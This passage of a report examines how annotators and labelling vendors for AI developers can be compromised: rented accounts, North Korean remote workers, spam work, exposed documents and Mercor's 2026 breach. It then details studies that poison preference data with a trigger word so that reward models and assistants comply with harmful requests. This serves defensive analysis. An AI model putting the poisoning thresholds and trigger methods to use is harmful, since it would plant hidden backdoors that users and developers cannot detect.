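Certain hourly projects use a program called Insightful, which can take regular screenshots so that Mercor can verify the hours worked. Those images may show the client's prompts and answers, putting confidential material in a system meant for payroll. Group chats spread project instructions further. 周 recounts that Forbes interviewed contractors on a Meta video project whose Slack channel had at one point held more than 5,000 people. Mercor's spokesperson disputed the accuracy of the reporting on that project. The screenshots and chats could both help an attacker learn what the developer wants and what reviewers accept, though neither lets a reader alter a label.

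Mercor also lets clients keep the data on their own platforms and use Mercor only to find and manage the experts. This removes Mercor's administrators from most of the data's path, but it doesn't stop an annotator from deliberately giving a wrong answer.

### Rival developers share vendors

Foody presents it as an advantage that laboratories and Mercor's other corporate clients draw on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure", and that lessons from one group help the company serve the other. The laboratories have reason to be uneasy, because they order data to fix their models' weaknesses, and a vendor that serves several of them learns what each one's models do badly.

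Sharing also affects who could tamper with the data. An annotator might work on projects for two developers, and a flaw in the vendor's platform could expose both. Ready-made products spread a fault more directly. Vendors now sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and a program or rubric scores the result. Dagher reports that an environment sold exclusively to one buyer costs four to five times as much as one sold to several. A faulty scoring rule in the cheaper kind would reach every buyer.

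Some of these buyers are Chinese. The best-known estimate, reported by Forbes, is that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about 500 million dollars a year with US data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate is therefore third-hand and covers labelling services in general.

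ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, published its own investigation on 11 November 2026. As EconoTimes summarises it, ChinaTalk connected nine vendors with work for Chinese laboratories:

- Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Invisible
- AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI and Eaglepoint

The type of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company. ChinaTalk's most specific finding came from data it had reviewed, which indicated that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee had made purchases, but did not identify what the employee bought. The research firm SemiAnalysis separately said it believed Surge had sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

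Mercor's chief executive has since confirmed that the company has Chinese clients. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that he said they bring in less than 1% of revenue, while Forbes had put the share at about 2%. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At a revenue rate of 2 billion dollars a year, those shares would be less than 20 million and about 40 million dollars. If the reported 500 million is roughly right, most of that money goes to other vendors. Mercor evidently wants more of it. Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients.

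Wu, Muldoon and Xia (2025) found in *Global data empires* that China and the United States largely relied on separate annotation systems. The reported sales suggest that the separation is weaker for expensive, specialised data. Dagher argues that the US government should restrict these sales, and points out that existing rules on bulk data cover personal information but exclude most AI training data.

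The political argument is mostly about whether US vendors are helping Chinese developers catch up, and less about poisoning. Buying an environment from Mercor does not let Alibaba edit the labels that Mercor prepares for OpenAI, although a customer could learn useful things about the vendor's methods. The buyer is more exposed, because a Chinese laboratory that trains on American data has to trust a supplier in a rival country, just as a US developer would if it bought Chinese labels.

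### Vendors change owners

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took a senior job at Meta. The deal made Meta the largest outside owner of a company that supplied its competitors. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with 1B revenue* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped using Scale because of the conflict of interest. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google also planned to leave.

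The stated worry was that Meta might learn its rivals' plans, and these reports contain no allegation that anyone altered a label. But the case shows that a vendor's loyalties can quickly come into question after a developer has trained on its work. The developer can cancel the contract in a day, but the old labels remain in its datasets and still influence any model trained on them.

*AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raises two concerns about ownership. Competitors might gain access to valuable data, and dependence on foreign vendors might introduce vulnerabilities into US models. Toloka, which also runs Mindrift, a platform that recruits experts for AI training, is an example of a company whose ownership has changed more than once. It began inside Yandex, the Russian search company. When Yandex's Russian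 operations went to new owners in 2024, Toloka stayed with Nebius, the Dutch-based group that kept several of the international businesses. In May 2025, Nebius announced a $72 million investment in Toloka led by Bezos Expeditions, Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Nebius kept most of the economic interest but gave up majority voting control, so a developer that checked only who owned most of Toloka could have been misled about who controlled it.

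Smaller deals create weaker versions of the same problem. Nvidia is an important Mercor customer and has also invested in the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of training environments that Foody had personally backed. Minority investors do not normally see other clients' data, so these investments are weak evidence of a security risk. An acquisition matters more because the buyer inherits the other company's staff, code and access. Surge's ownership has looked steadier, since its founder holds about 75% of the company, although it discussed raising outside money in 2025.

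### Work passes through subcontractors

A developer's contract with a vendor may not name the company that recruits the annotators. Mercor entered the data business through such an arrangement. 周 reports that Mercor recruited more than a thousand engineers for leading model developers through Scale, then began selling to developers directly after some contractors complained about payment and management. Katya first found Mercor through a job advertisement from another firm, Crossing Hurdles.

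虎嗅网 describes a harsher form of subcontracting in China. In its example, an order worth 5 million yuan (about 740,000 dollars) passed through so many layers of subcontractors that the price had fallen to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item before the work was done. The suppliers labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the other 95%, presumably because they expected the buyer to check only the beginning. The article also describes experts lending their names to data they had not produced.

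This was fraud for profit, and random checks should expose anything so crude. If a buyer picked three items at random from that order, the chance that all three came from the careful 5% would be about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). A saboteur could alter far fewer labels. If 0.5% were altered, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰), and a false preference that did turn up might look like an honest disagreement.

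Buyers have responded by testing each vendor's data separately. They train a model with and without a batch, compare the results, and blacklist suppliers whose data does not help. This is a good way to find padding, but it is much less likely to find data that improves the model in general while also planting a rare behaviour.

Each extra layer of subcontracting also makes the records less reliable. The developer may have a contract with one company, which has an invoice from another, and only the last firm knows who did the work. If that firm has broken the rules, it also has the strongest reason to hide who the workers were. At a few yuan per item, it cannot afford much screening.

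### What developers disclose

OpenAI named Upwork and Scale as suppliers in its account of InstructGPT. Recent documents for commercial assistants tend to describe the kind of data without naming the supplier. The "human trainers" in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 could be employees, lawyers recruited by Mercor, or workers hired through several layers of subcontractors. The human-preference data that Google DeepMind lists for Gemini 3 Pro could come from any of these sources.

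Vendors publish some of the missing information themselves, such as Mercor's platform guide and its figures for active contractors. The commercially sensitive facts have mostly come from other sources. The publication The Information obtained a document showing that Mercor gets 91% of its revenue from model developers. Reuters cited unnamed sources for its report that Google planned to leave Scale. Such reports can be accurate, but they rarely show which vendor worked on which model, let alone how much of the vendor's data the developer used.

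Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Code names protect a client's research plans, and an annotator who doesn't know the client will find it harder to target a particular assistant. However, an assistant's style or a careless instruction may still reveal the developer.

People outside the companies bear the consequences when something goes wrong at a vendor. After attackers breached Mercor in March 2026, Meta paused its work with the company, and the public learned of the pause from Wired. ChatGPT and Claude users could read that both OpenAI and Anthropic had been Mercor clients, but they could not find out whether their assistant had been trained on data from the affected systems.

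## How annotators and labelling vendors can be compromised

The intruders who took data from Mercor in March 2026 got in through a free piece of software that Mercor had installed. At Scale AI and its freelance platform Outlier, much of the reported trouble came from contractors, some of whom rented out their accounts while others pasted in text from a chatbot. All of these failures leave a developer with data it can't fully trust, but only some give an attacker the control over particular labels needed to choose what a model learns.

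| Kind of compromise | Who causes it | What that person could do |
|---|---|---|
| A worker who is not the person the vendor vetted | Someone using a rented, bought or invented identity | Read project material and submit labels in another person's name |
| Careless or machine-written work | A contractor who wants pay for little effort | Lower the quality of the data, with no particular result in mind |
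| A malicious insider | An annotator, reviewer or administrator with legitimate access | Falsify chosen labels, or approve false ones |
| A stolen account or tampered tool | An outsider with a working password, key or link | Whatever the account or tool allows, possibly across many projects |
| Pressure on the vendor | An owner or a government | Make the vendor's own staff hand over data or change it |

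Published accounts usually establish whether outsiders could read a vendor's data. They give much less evidence about whether those outsiders could also have changed it, and even less about whether anyone did.

### Accounts for rent

Outlier asks new workers for a name, address, phone number, photo ID and tax details, but the person who logs in later may be someone else. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market on Facebook and WhatsApp for verified accounts at Outlier and similar companies, including CrowdGen and Prolific. Outlier's pay rates depend on the worker's country, so somebody in Kenya can earn far more through a Canadian or Italian account, even after the account's owner takes a share. To appear local, the worker uses a residential proxy, a service that makes a connection seem to come from a private home in the chosen country. Outlier looks for ordinary VPNs,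 whose addresses are well known, but residential proxies are harder to spot.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, ran two undercover experiments. In the first, a reporter posed as a Spanish resident in a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the supposed resident's name. He began the registration through a Spanish proxy, and Outlier sent a text message to the reporter's phone. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID. The man said he prepared ten such accounts for work each day, but his word is the only evidence for this.

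The reporter also tried to buy a finished account under the same alias. The seller wanted 70 dollars, then 30 more for a browser add-on, then another 50. The reporter paid the first 100 dollars but never received a login.

For the second experiment, the reporters posed as a Romanian who owned Outlier accounts and offered 40% of the earnings to anyone who did the work. Six people in Kenya showed interest. One said he already worked on a Canadian account whose owner gave him half. Another sent images of an Italian account that showed dates, project names and the address of his proxy. A third said he ran a team, but that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and he couldn't work out why.

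The reporters never completed a false registration, logged in to a borrowed account or had anyone submit work for them, so the experiments don't show that a stranger can get labels past Outlier's checks. The images of the Italian account are better evidence that someone has done so, though the 40 blocked accounts suggest that the checks catch many attempts.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work, and whether the trade might give malicious actors access to sensitive material. Outlier did not answer directly. Its spokesperson said that every contributor "must pass identity verification before accessing work" and that the company also monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. An identity check before someone starts work can't show who does the later tasks, so Outlier has to rely mostly on behavioural monitoring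 to detect when someone else is using an account.

Business Insider found the same trade on a larger scale. According to the extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider's reporters identified at least 100 Facebook groups selling real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged the problem. Scale's internal documents showed that the company had been fighting duplicate accounts and VPN misuse for years. The number of groups is not a reliable measure of the number of working accounts, because some sellers, like the one who took AlgorithmWatch's 100 dollars, may not have any accounts to sell.

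Someone using another person's annotator account can see whatever the project shows its annotators and can submit labels. They could leak data or corrupt it, but AlgorithmWatch reports no case of anyone planting false labels this way. The people it met wanted wages, which they could lose by working badly, since the man with the Canadian account said that accounts were suspended for poor work. A saboteur could use the same market, though. The reporter tried and failed to buy an account that supposedly paid 35 dollars an hour, and the first asking price was only two hours' wages.

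One person with many accounts is a greater poisoning risk than several people sharing one account. Suppose someone controls 40 of a project's 400 accounts. If the vendor sends each comparison to one account at random, that person decides 10% of the labels. If the vendor sends each comparison to three accounts and takes the majority vote, that person controls the majority about 3% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028).

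Voting protects much less on close calls, where one dishonest vote decides the result if the two honest annotators disagree. OpenAI's InstructGPT annotators disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. At that rate, split votes add another 6.6 percentage points (3 × 0.1 × 0.9² × 0.27), and the saboteur decides more than 9% of comparisons, almost as many as without voting. But someone trying to make a plainly harmful answer win would target pairs on which honest annotators rarely disagree, and 3% is the better estimate for those.

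### North Korean remote workers

A government can also have workers take jobs under false identities. Okta, which sells login and identity software, studied the online services used by people whom US authorities and other trusted parties had identified as North Korean agents. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* describes how these people get remote technical jobs at foreign companies, mainly to earn money for North Korea's heavily sanctioned government.

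Helpers in Western countries lend real identity documents and receive the laptop the employer sends. They keep it running in a "laptop farm", a house or office full of such machines, and the worker connects to it from abroad. US authorities allege that one farm in Arizona helped place more than 300 people in technical jobs. An indictment from January 2025 concerns jobs at 64 organisations.

Okta found that the helpers rely heavily on AI. They use it to write CVs, test those CVs against the software that screens applications, and handle correspondence for many invented candidates at once. They also use services in which an AI agent runs a practice interview by webcam and then critiques the candidate's answers and lighting. Some suspected North Korean candidates have used live deepfake video in real interviews.

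Okta describes the workers as opportunists who apply for whatever remote technical jobs are available, especially temporary ones in software. It doesn't name labelling vendors as targets, but they offer many jobs of this kind. Mercor also uses AI interviews of the sort these candidates rehearse. Some of the workers have probably applied to labelling vendors, but that is an inference from the type of work.

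Even if some of these workers have been hired, they probably did not take the job to poison data. A worker who wants to keep a salary as long as possible has good reason to label well. But the employer behind the worker can change the instructions. According to Okta, US agencies have identified several unusual cases in which such workers used their access for espionage or extortion. A worker already on a labelling project could presumably receive new orders too.

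### Careless and machine-written work

The best-documented quality failure at a vendor involved Bulba Experts, a Scale programme that was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI systems. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises what the business magazine Inc. found in internal documents about the programme. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded it with what Scale's documents called spam: gibberish, wrong information and reasoning copied from a chatbot.

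Many spammers were paid for their submissions. A former manager who had reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that Scale's staff once assigned 800 spammers to the team, and that there were too few people to track them down. Some who were caught came back through a VPN. Scale barred or removed contributors from particular countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, and advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect machine-written text.

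Scale's spokesperson, whom ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) identifies as Joe Osborne, said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. In a passage ArnoldIT quotes, Inc. says only that the episode "raises the question" of whether unqualified workers once muddied Google's data.

The two accounts are compatible, because Scale could have taken in a great deal of spam and still removed most of it before delivery. Neither side has published a count of how much spam was delivered. The documents concern bad work by people inside the project, so there was no leak to investigate. Bad data certainly entered Scale's systems, but whether it reached one of Google's models is unknown. Landymore reports no evidence that the contractors wanted to influence a model.

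Laziness and sabotage affect the data differently. If 75% of honest annotators prefer the first of two answers, and a fifth of all labels come from contractors who click at random, the first answer wins 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5). The ideal gap between the two scores shrinks from about 1.10 to 0.85, but random clicking alone could never reverse their order. A saboteur could reverse it by consistently choosing the second answer.

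Copying text from a chatbot introduces errors that are less random than those from careless clicking. If hundreds of contractors paste answers from the same model, its habits and mistakes recur in the data. The risk is especially high for written answers because supervised fine-tuning teaches the new model to reproduce them. The contractors wouldn't have chosen these errors and probably wouldn't know about them, but their work could still push the model in a consistent direction.

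The Bulba case also gives some indication of how hard it would have been for a saboteur to join. People who lacked the required degrees and did obviously bad work stayed on the project, and sometimes returned after Scale had removed them. A saboteur who did careful work on most tasks would have been harder to notice. However, this evidence covers only one vendor in 2023 and 2024, and vendors may have tightened their checks since. An American who worked for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

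### What a dishonest insider could reach

Annotators sometimes need to see real conversations to do their jobs. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, describes Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers, hired through the platforms Outlier and Alignerr, who reviewed people's chats with Meta's AI. They said that users often gave real names, phone numbers and email addresses. A dishonest contractor could copy this personal data without breaking into anything, and could also submit false judgements on the chats. The interviews are evidence only of what the contractors could read.

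The reporting on Outlier, Scale and Mercor describes people who wanted money for little work, people who worked under borrowed names, and thieves who wanted data to sell. It contains no case of an annotator who gave false labels to change how a model behaves.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products. The intern was not an annotator, so the case shows that an insider may want to damage a model but gives little evidence of what an annotator could do with labels.

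The lack of a known case among annotators is only weak evidence that none has occurred. A false preference can pass for an honest opinion, so a vendor might never recognise one as deliberate. If it did, it could dismiss the annotator and tell only the client. US states require companies to notify people when thieves take certain kinds of personal information, but those laws don't apply to falsified labels.

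### Scale's open documents

Outsiders can sometimes read a labelling vendor's files without stealing a password. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* says the reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other project material. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had turned off public sharing for documents in its systems.

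The files were certainly exposed, since the reporters read them. A link is weak protection because it works for anyone who has it. Many contractors come and go on these projects, and any of them could have forwarded a link or kept it after leaving. The manuals would have helped a rival learn what Google was working on and a saboteur learn what reviewers expected.

Anyone with the link could also have edited some of the documents. TechRepublic doesn't specify whether these contained instructions, training data or something less important. Changing the instructions could have done the most damage. For example, if a manual told annotators to mark down any answer that recommends a medicine without mentioning its risks, and somebody deleted that line, hundreds of conscientious people might start approving such answers, with labels as sincere as a biased reviewer's.

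TechRepublic reports no unauthorised edits. Google Docs normally keeps a history of changes, so Scale could have compared the current manuals with earlier versions, although the history would list anyone who edited without signing in only as anonymous. Annotators or Google's staff would probably have questioned a large change, but a small one might have looked like a routine update, since project instructions change often.

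### The breach at Mercor

Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected when criminals tampered with LiteLLM, a free software library that lets programs send requests to more than 100 language models in the same format. Programmers download LiteLLM nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP began the attack by compromising Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for weaknesses. This gave the group a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, which it used to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that LiteLLM's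 own evidence also pointed to a compromised PyPI account.

One malicious version of LiteLLM ran its hidden code when a program loaded the library. The other ran it whenever any Python program started on the machine. Both collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attackers.

The Next Web says the two versions were available for only about 40 minutes. The intruder's access to Mercor lasted much longer. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts dated 25 June, says that somebody had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Stolen credentials go on working after the software that stole them is gone, until the owner replaces them. (The Next Web dates the malicious release to 27 March, which is hard to square with access from 24 March. Mercor's date is probably the better one, since it comes from the completed investigation.)

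Mercor acknowledged the incident at the turn of the month, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks on computer networks, counted the company as the first organisation to officially confirm that TeamPCP's campaign had affected it. By then the extortion gang Lapsus$ was claiming to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that TeamPCP had apparently begun working with Lapsus$, but it was unclear how the gang had obtained the data.

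Much of what has since circulated about the breach comes from the gang or from people suing Mercor.

| Subject | What Mercor has confirmed | What others allege |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | An intruder downloaded data; Mercor gives no volume | Lapsus$: up to four terabytes |
| Contractors' information | Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | Plaintiffs: Social Security numbers and other data of more than 40,000 people, recorded interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots |
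| Clients' information | A "very limited" effect | Unconfirmed reports online: some clients' datasets and details of their secret projects |
| Mercor's own systems | Access to "some" systems; no employee data affected | Lapsus$: 939 gigabytes of source code and a 211-gigabyte user database |

The two accounts of the contractors' information conflict less than they seem to. Forty thousand people would be 0.8% of five million, which a company might call a very limited subset. Lapsus$ also published samples to support its claims. Nolan, citing TechCrunch, describes apparent Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the gang had real data, but they can't confirm the total.

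The alleged exposure of screenshots matters to clients as well as contractors. The press report extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* lists images of workers' computers among the material allegedly exposed in the breach. If the images came from Mercor's time-tracking software, they could show the work of a client that kept its data on its own platform and thought it was safe from such a breach.

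#### How the clients and contractors responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but did not stop its projects. In early April, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had made no public comment and that Google was understood to be assessing how far the breach reached. Meta later ended the relationship because of its security review, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*.

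Contractors started suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive, a trade publication, found at least four proposed class actions in federal court in California that month, alleging negligence and breach of privacy, among other claims. By late April there were at least seven, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*. Hausfeld, the law firm that published *Mercor Data Breach*, filed one of them on 21 April.

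Some of the suits cover more than the theft. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors, used their recorded interviews to train AI without properly telling them, and broke federal rules by sharing background checks with its partners. Mercor denies the claims and calls them speculative. For the security of training data, the suits are useful mainly because they may force Mercor to disclose what it stored and who could access it.

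#### Whether the intruder could have changed training data

TechInformed reports that the malicious software's targets included keys to cloud accounts and passwords to databases. Such credentials often let their holder change data as well as read it. TechInformed also reports that Mercor's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion; people with ordinary access to Airtable or Notion can usually edit the content there. An intruder with the right credentials could therefore have changed a rubric or a batch of labels before delivery. Mercor hasn't published which credentials the intruder obtained or what they permitted.

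On 25 June Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation with Google's Mandiant and other specialists. It said the effect on customers was small because many of them work on their own platforms. Mercor also said it had shared specific findings with each customer, and listed improvements such as regularly replacing credentials and monitoring around the clock. The announcement and the letter to experts cover information that the intruder reached or took, but not whether anyone checked the training data for changes.

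The intruder probably didn't alter any labels. Like the Fireworks intruders, an extortion gang would have had little to gain from doing so. It would also have had only about a week to understand a project and make changes that looked normal. But this conclusion rests on motive and difficulty. There is no public evidence that anyone altered the data or compared it with a copy from before 24 March.

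#### Mercor's position since

In the June announcement, Mercor said "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab. Dina still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July.

The breach does not seem to have hurt Mercor's growth. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports that the new valuation was double that of October 2025 and that Nvidia, Salesforce and Zoom all invested. The prospect of losing a client may therefore give vendors less incentive to protect data than one would expect. Perhaps the other developers saw private findings that reassured them, or had few alternatives.

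### Pressure from an owner or a government

In all the cases so far, someone bypassed the vendor's management, but an owner or a government could act through that management. After Meta bought a stake in Scale, other developers had to consider what Meta could ask Scale's managers to do. Palazzolo's *What Meta Gains From Scale CEO Alex Wang* reports that even some of Scale's investors were unsure what the deal meant for the company's future.

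A vendor's owner could ask to see a rival's project instructions, or have the vendor give the rival worse data. Seeing the instructions is much more tempting, because it leaves the data unchanged and the rival may never find out. Tampering would put the owner's investment at risk. Meta's purchase valued Scale at about 29 billion dollars, and proof that Scale had sabotaged a customer would have destroyed much of that value. No one has publicly accused Meta of doing either.

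A vendor's new owner also cannot alter labels that customers received before the sale. Meta, for example, could not have influenced the labels Scale delivered to Google or OpenAI in 2024. At most, it could have learned about that work from Scale's records. A developer worried about tampering would need to check the labels it received after the deal, which it can do only if it recorded when each batch arrived.

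Governments can use the law to pressure annotators and vendors. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and other countries, including the United States, can compel companies to hand over certain data. Osawa reports that Mercor wants to open its Asian office in 2027, but does not say where. An office in China would put some of Mercor's staff under Chinese law. The risk would depend on what those staff could access. Salespeople who can't open other clients' projects could reveal little, but an administrator of the shared platform could be forced to reveal a great deal. There is no public evidence that any government has pressed a labelling vendor to reveal data or do anything worse.

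A government that wanted false labels would probably find it easier to place a few annotators than to pressure a vendor. Pressuring a vendor requires the cooperation of managers, and often of engineers and reviewers, any of whom might refuse or tell the client. An annotator using a false name only has to pass the entrance checks and do convincing work. If the vendor notices something wrong, it may assume the annotator is just a bad contractor and close the account.

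## What poisoned preference labels do to a model

A malicious annotator's false labels can sabotage the assistant only if they change the reward model and the reward model then changes the assistant. The second step happens at a stage of training where the assistant writes its own answers and no annotator sees them. Researchers have found the reward model fairly easy to corrupt. Whether this changes the assistant depends on how many labels are false and what else the attacker can alter.

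### Misleading the reward model

Rando and Tramèr carried out the founding study of this attack. Their attacker does the same job as the annotators behind a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, who wrote a prompt, read two answers from a model and marked the less harmful one. The attacker writes prompts that ask for something harmful, ends each with a secret trigger word, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The aim is a universal backdoor, so that anyone who later adds the word to a harmful request on any subject can get an answer that the assistant would otherwise refuse to give.

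Collecting new labels would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the annotator. They picked random comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public data, which has about 42,500, added the trigger to each prompt they picked, and swapped the labels on the two answers. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, built on Meta's open-weight LLaMA-2. They measured how often each model scored the safer answer higher on about 2,200 new comparisons, once as written and once with the trigger added to every prompt.

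| Poisoned share of the data | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% (212 comparisons) | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 212 poisoned comparisons, the smaller reward model preferred the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs. That reverses its overall tendency, but only slightly, since a model that ignored harm would prefer the harmful answer in 50% of pairs. A complete reversal, in which the model chose wrongly wherever the clean one chose correctly, would give an accuracy of about 27%. The smaller model came close to that at a 5% poisoning rate, and doubling the rate to 10% added very little. As the rate rose,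 the model also preferred harmful answers more confidently, with a wider gap between its scores for the two answers.

On ordinary prompts, both models stayed within about 1.5 points of their clean accuracy even at 10% poisoning, so routine testing would have missed it.

(The paper's text gives slightly different baselines in different places. Its introduction has accuracy falling from 75% to 44%, which matches the average of the two model sizes, while a later passage gives 73% for the smaller model alone. It also once prints the lowest poisoning rate as 0.05%. That is a slip, because 212 comparisons are 0.5% of the set and 0.05% would be only 21.)

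Six other trigger strings, one of them a single symbol, worked about as well as the original. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning only the comparisons in which one answer was much more harmful than the other. This gave no consistent advantage over random selection, since it was weaker at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and stronger at 3%.

### From the reward model to the assistant

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train assistants of both sizes by reinforcement learning with PPO. They tested each assistant on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score the answers for harm. The backdoor appeared in both sizes when 5% of the data was poisoned and grew stronger at 10%. So an attacker needed about 2,100 false comparisons to backdoor the assistant, compared with 212 to mislead the reward model.

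One reason is that PPO can reinforce only what the assistant produces. It does not train on the harmful answers that the annotator marked as better, so an assistant that almost always refuses gives the reward model few harmful answers to reward. Suppose the assistant initially complies with one harmful request in 20, and training goes through each prompt once. At a poisoning rate of 5%, about 2,100 prompts contain the trigger, and the assistant complies with roughly 106 of them. At 0.5%, it complies with about 11, which gives it very little to learn from.

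The reward must also outweigh the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Under the optimal policy, a score advantage of r multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(r / β). With β = 0.1, the chance of a harmful answer rises from 1% to only about 7% if the reward model scores it 0.2 higher than a refusal, but to above 99% if it scores it 1.0 higher. These numbers are illustrative, and real training stops well short of the optimal policy, but they show why a reward model that barely prefers harm may have little effect on the assistant.

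A higher poisoning rate therefore helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and by putting more triggered prompts into the final stage, PPO. The second benefit depends on the developer reusing the same prompts to train the reward model and the assistant, an assumption Rando and Tramèr state explicitly. With fresh prompts, the trigger would never appear during PPO, so the assistant would not learn what it does.

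The threshold can be lower than 5%. When Rando and Tramèr ran PPO over the data twice, 3% was enough, though the backdoor was weaker than at 5% with a single pass. 3% was also enough when they poisoned only prompts about murder, but that backdoor worked well on murder prompts and poorly on other harmful topics.

They suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with honest disagreement among annotators. This seems unlikely to explain the 5% threshold, because disagreement affects the labels, and the reward model, which learns directly from those labels, was the part that was easy to mislead.

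The finished assistants also kept their safety scores on ordinary prompts, but this is weaker evidence of stealth than the reward models' unchanged accuracy. In some of the paper's sample answers, the assistants trained on 10% poisoned data reply to an ordinary harmful prompt with just three dots. This reply scores well because it is harmless, but a developer would probably wonder why the assistant gave it. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process was brittle and sometimes produced useless text.

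### Help from the fine-tuning data

Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, so the models in this study had already been trained to give harmful answers after the trigger. They explain in a footnote that they did this for simplicity and that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too.

Later work puts that in doubt. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training stages separately and together, using the same Anthropic data with Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. Replacing 2% of those refusals (90 examples) with harmful answers tied to a trigger produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Then training the model on clean preferences, with either PPO or DPO, reduced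 the success rate to nearly zero.

Poisoning only the preference data used for the reward model and PPO also failed. In tests on the smallest Qwen model, even a rate of 5% produced no meaningful backdoor. But when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages, the backdoor came back. They conclude that clean preference training had switched off the backdoor from fine-tuning without removing it. The two attacks seem to complement each other because the poisoned fine-tuning examples make the assistant give some harmful answers after the trigger, which the poisoned reward model can then reward.

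This suggests that an annotator who only compares answers is in a weaker position than the 5% figure implies. An annotator who also writes example answers, or has an accomplice who does, is more dangerous. The finding doesn't refute the footnote, because the experiments differ in several ways. Sanderson and colleagues used newer models that had been trained to refuse, and their trigger was an ordinary phrase, which may be harder to learn than a made-up codeword.

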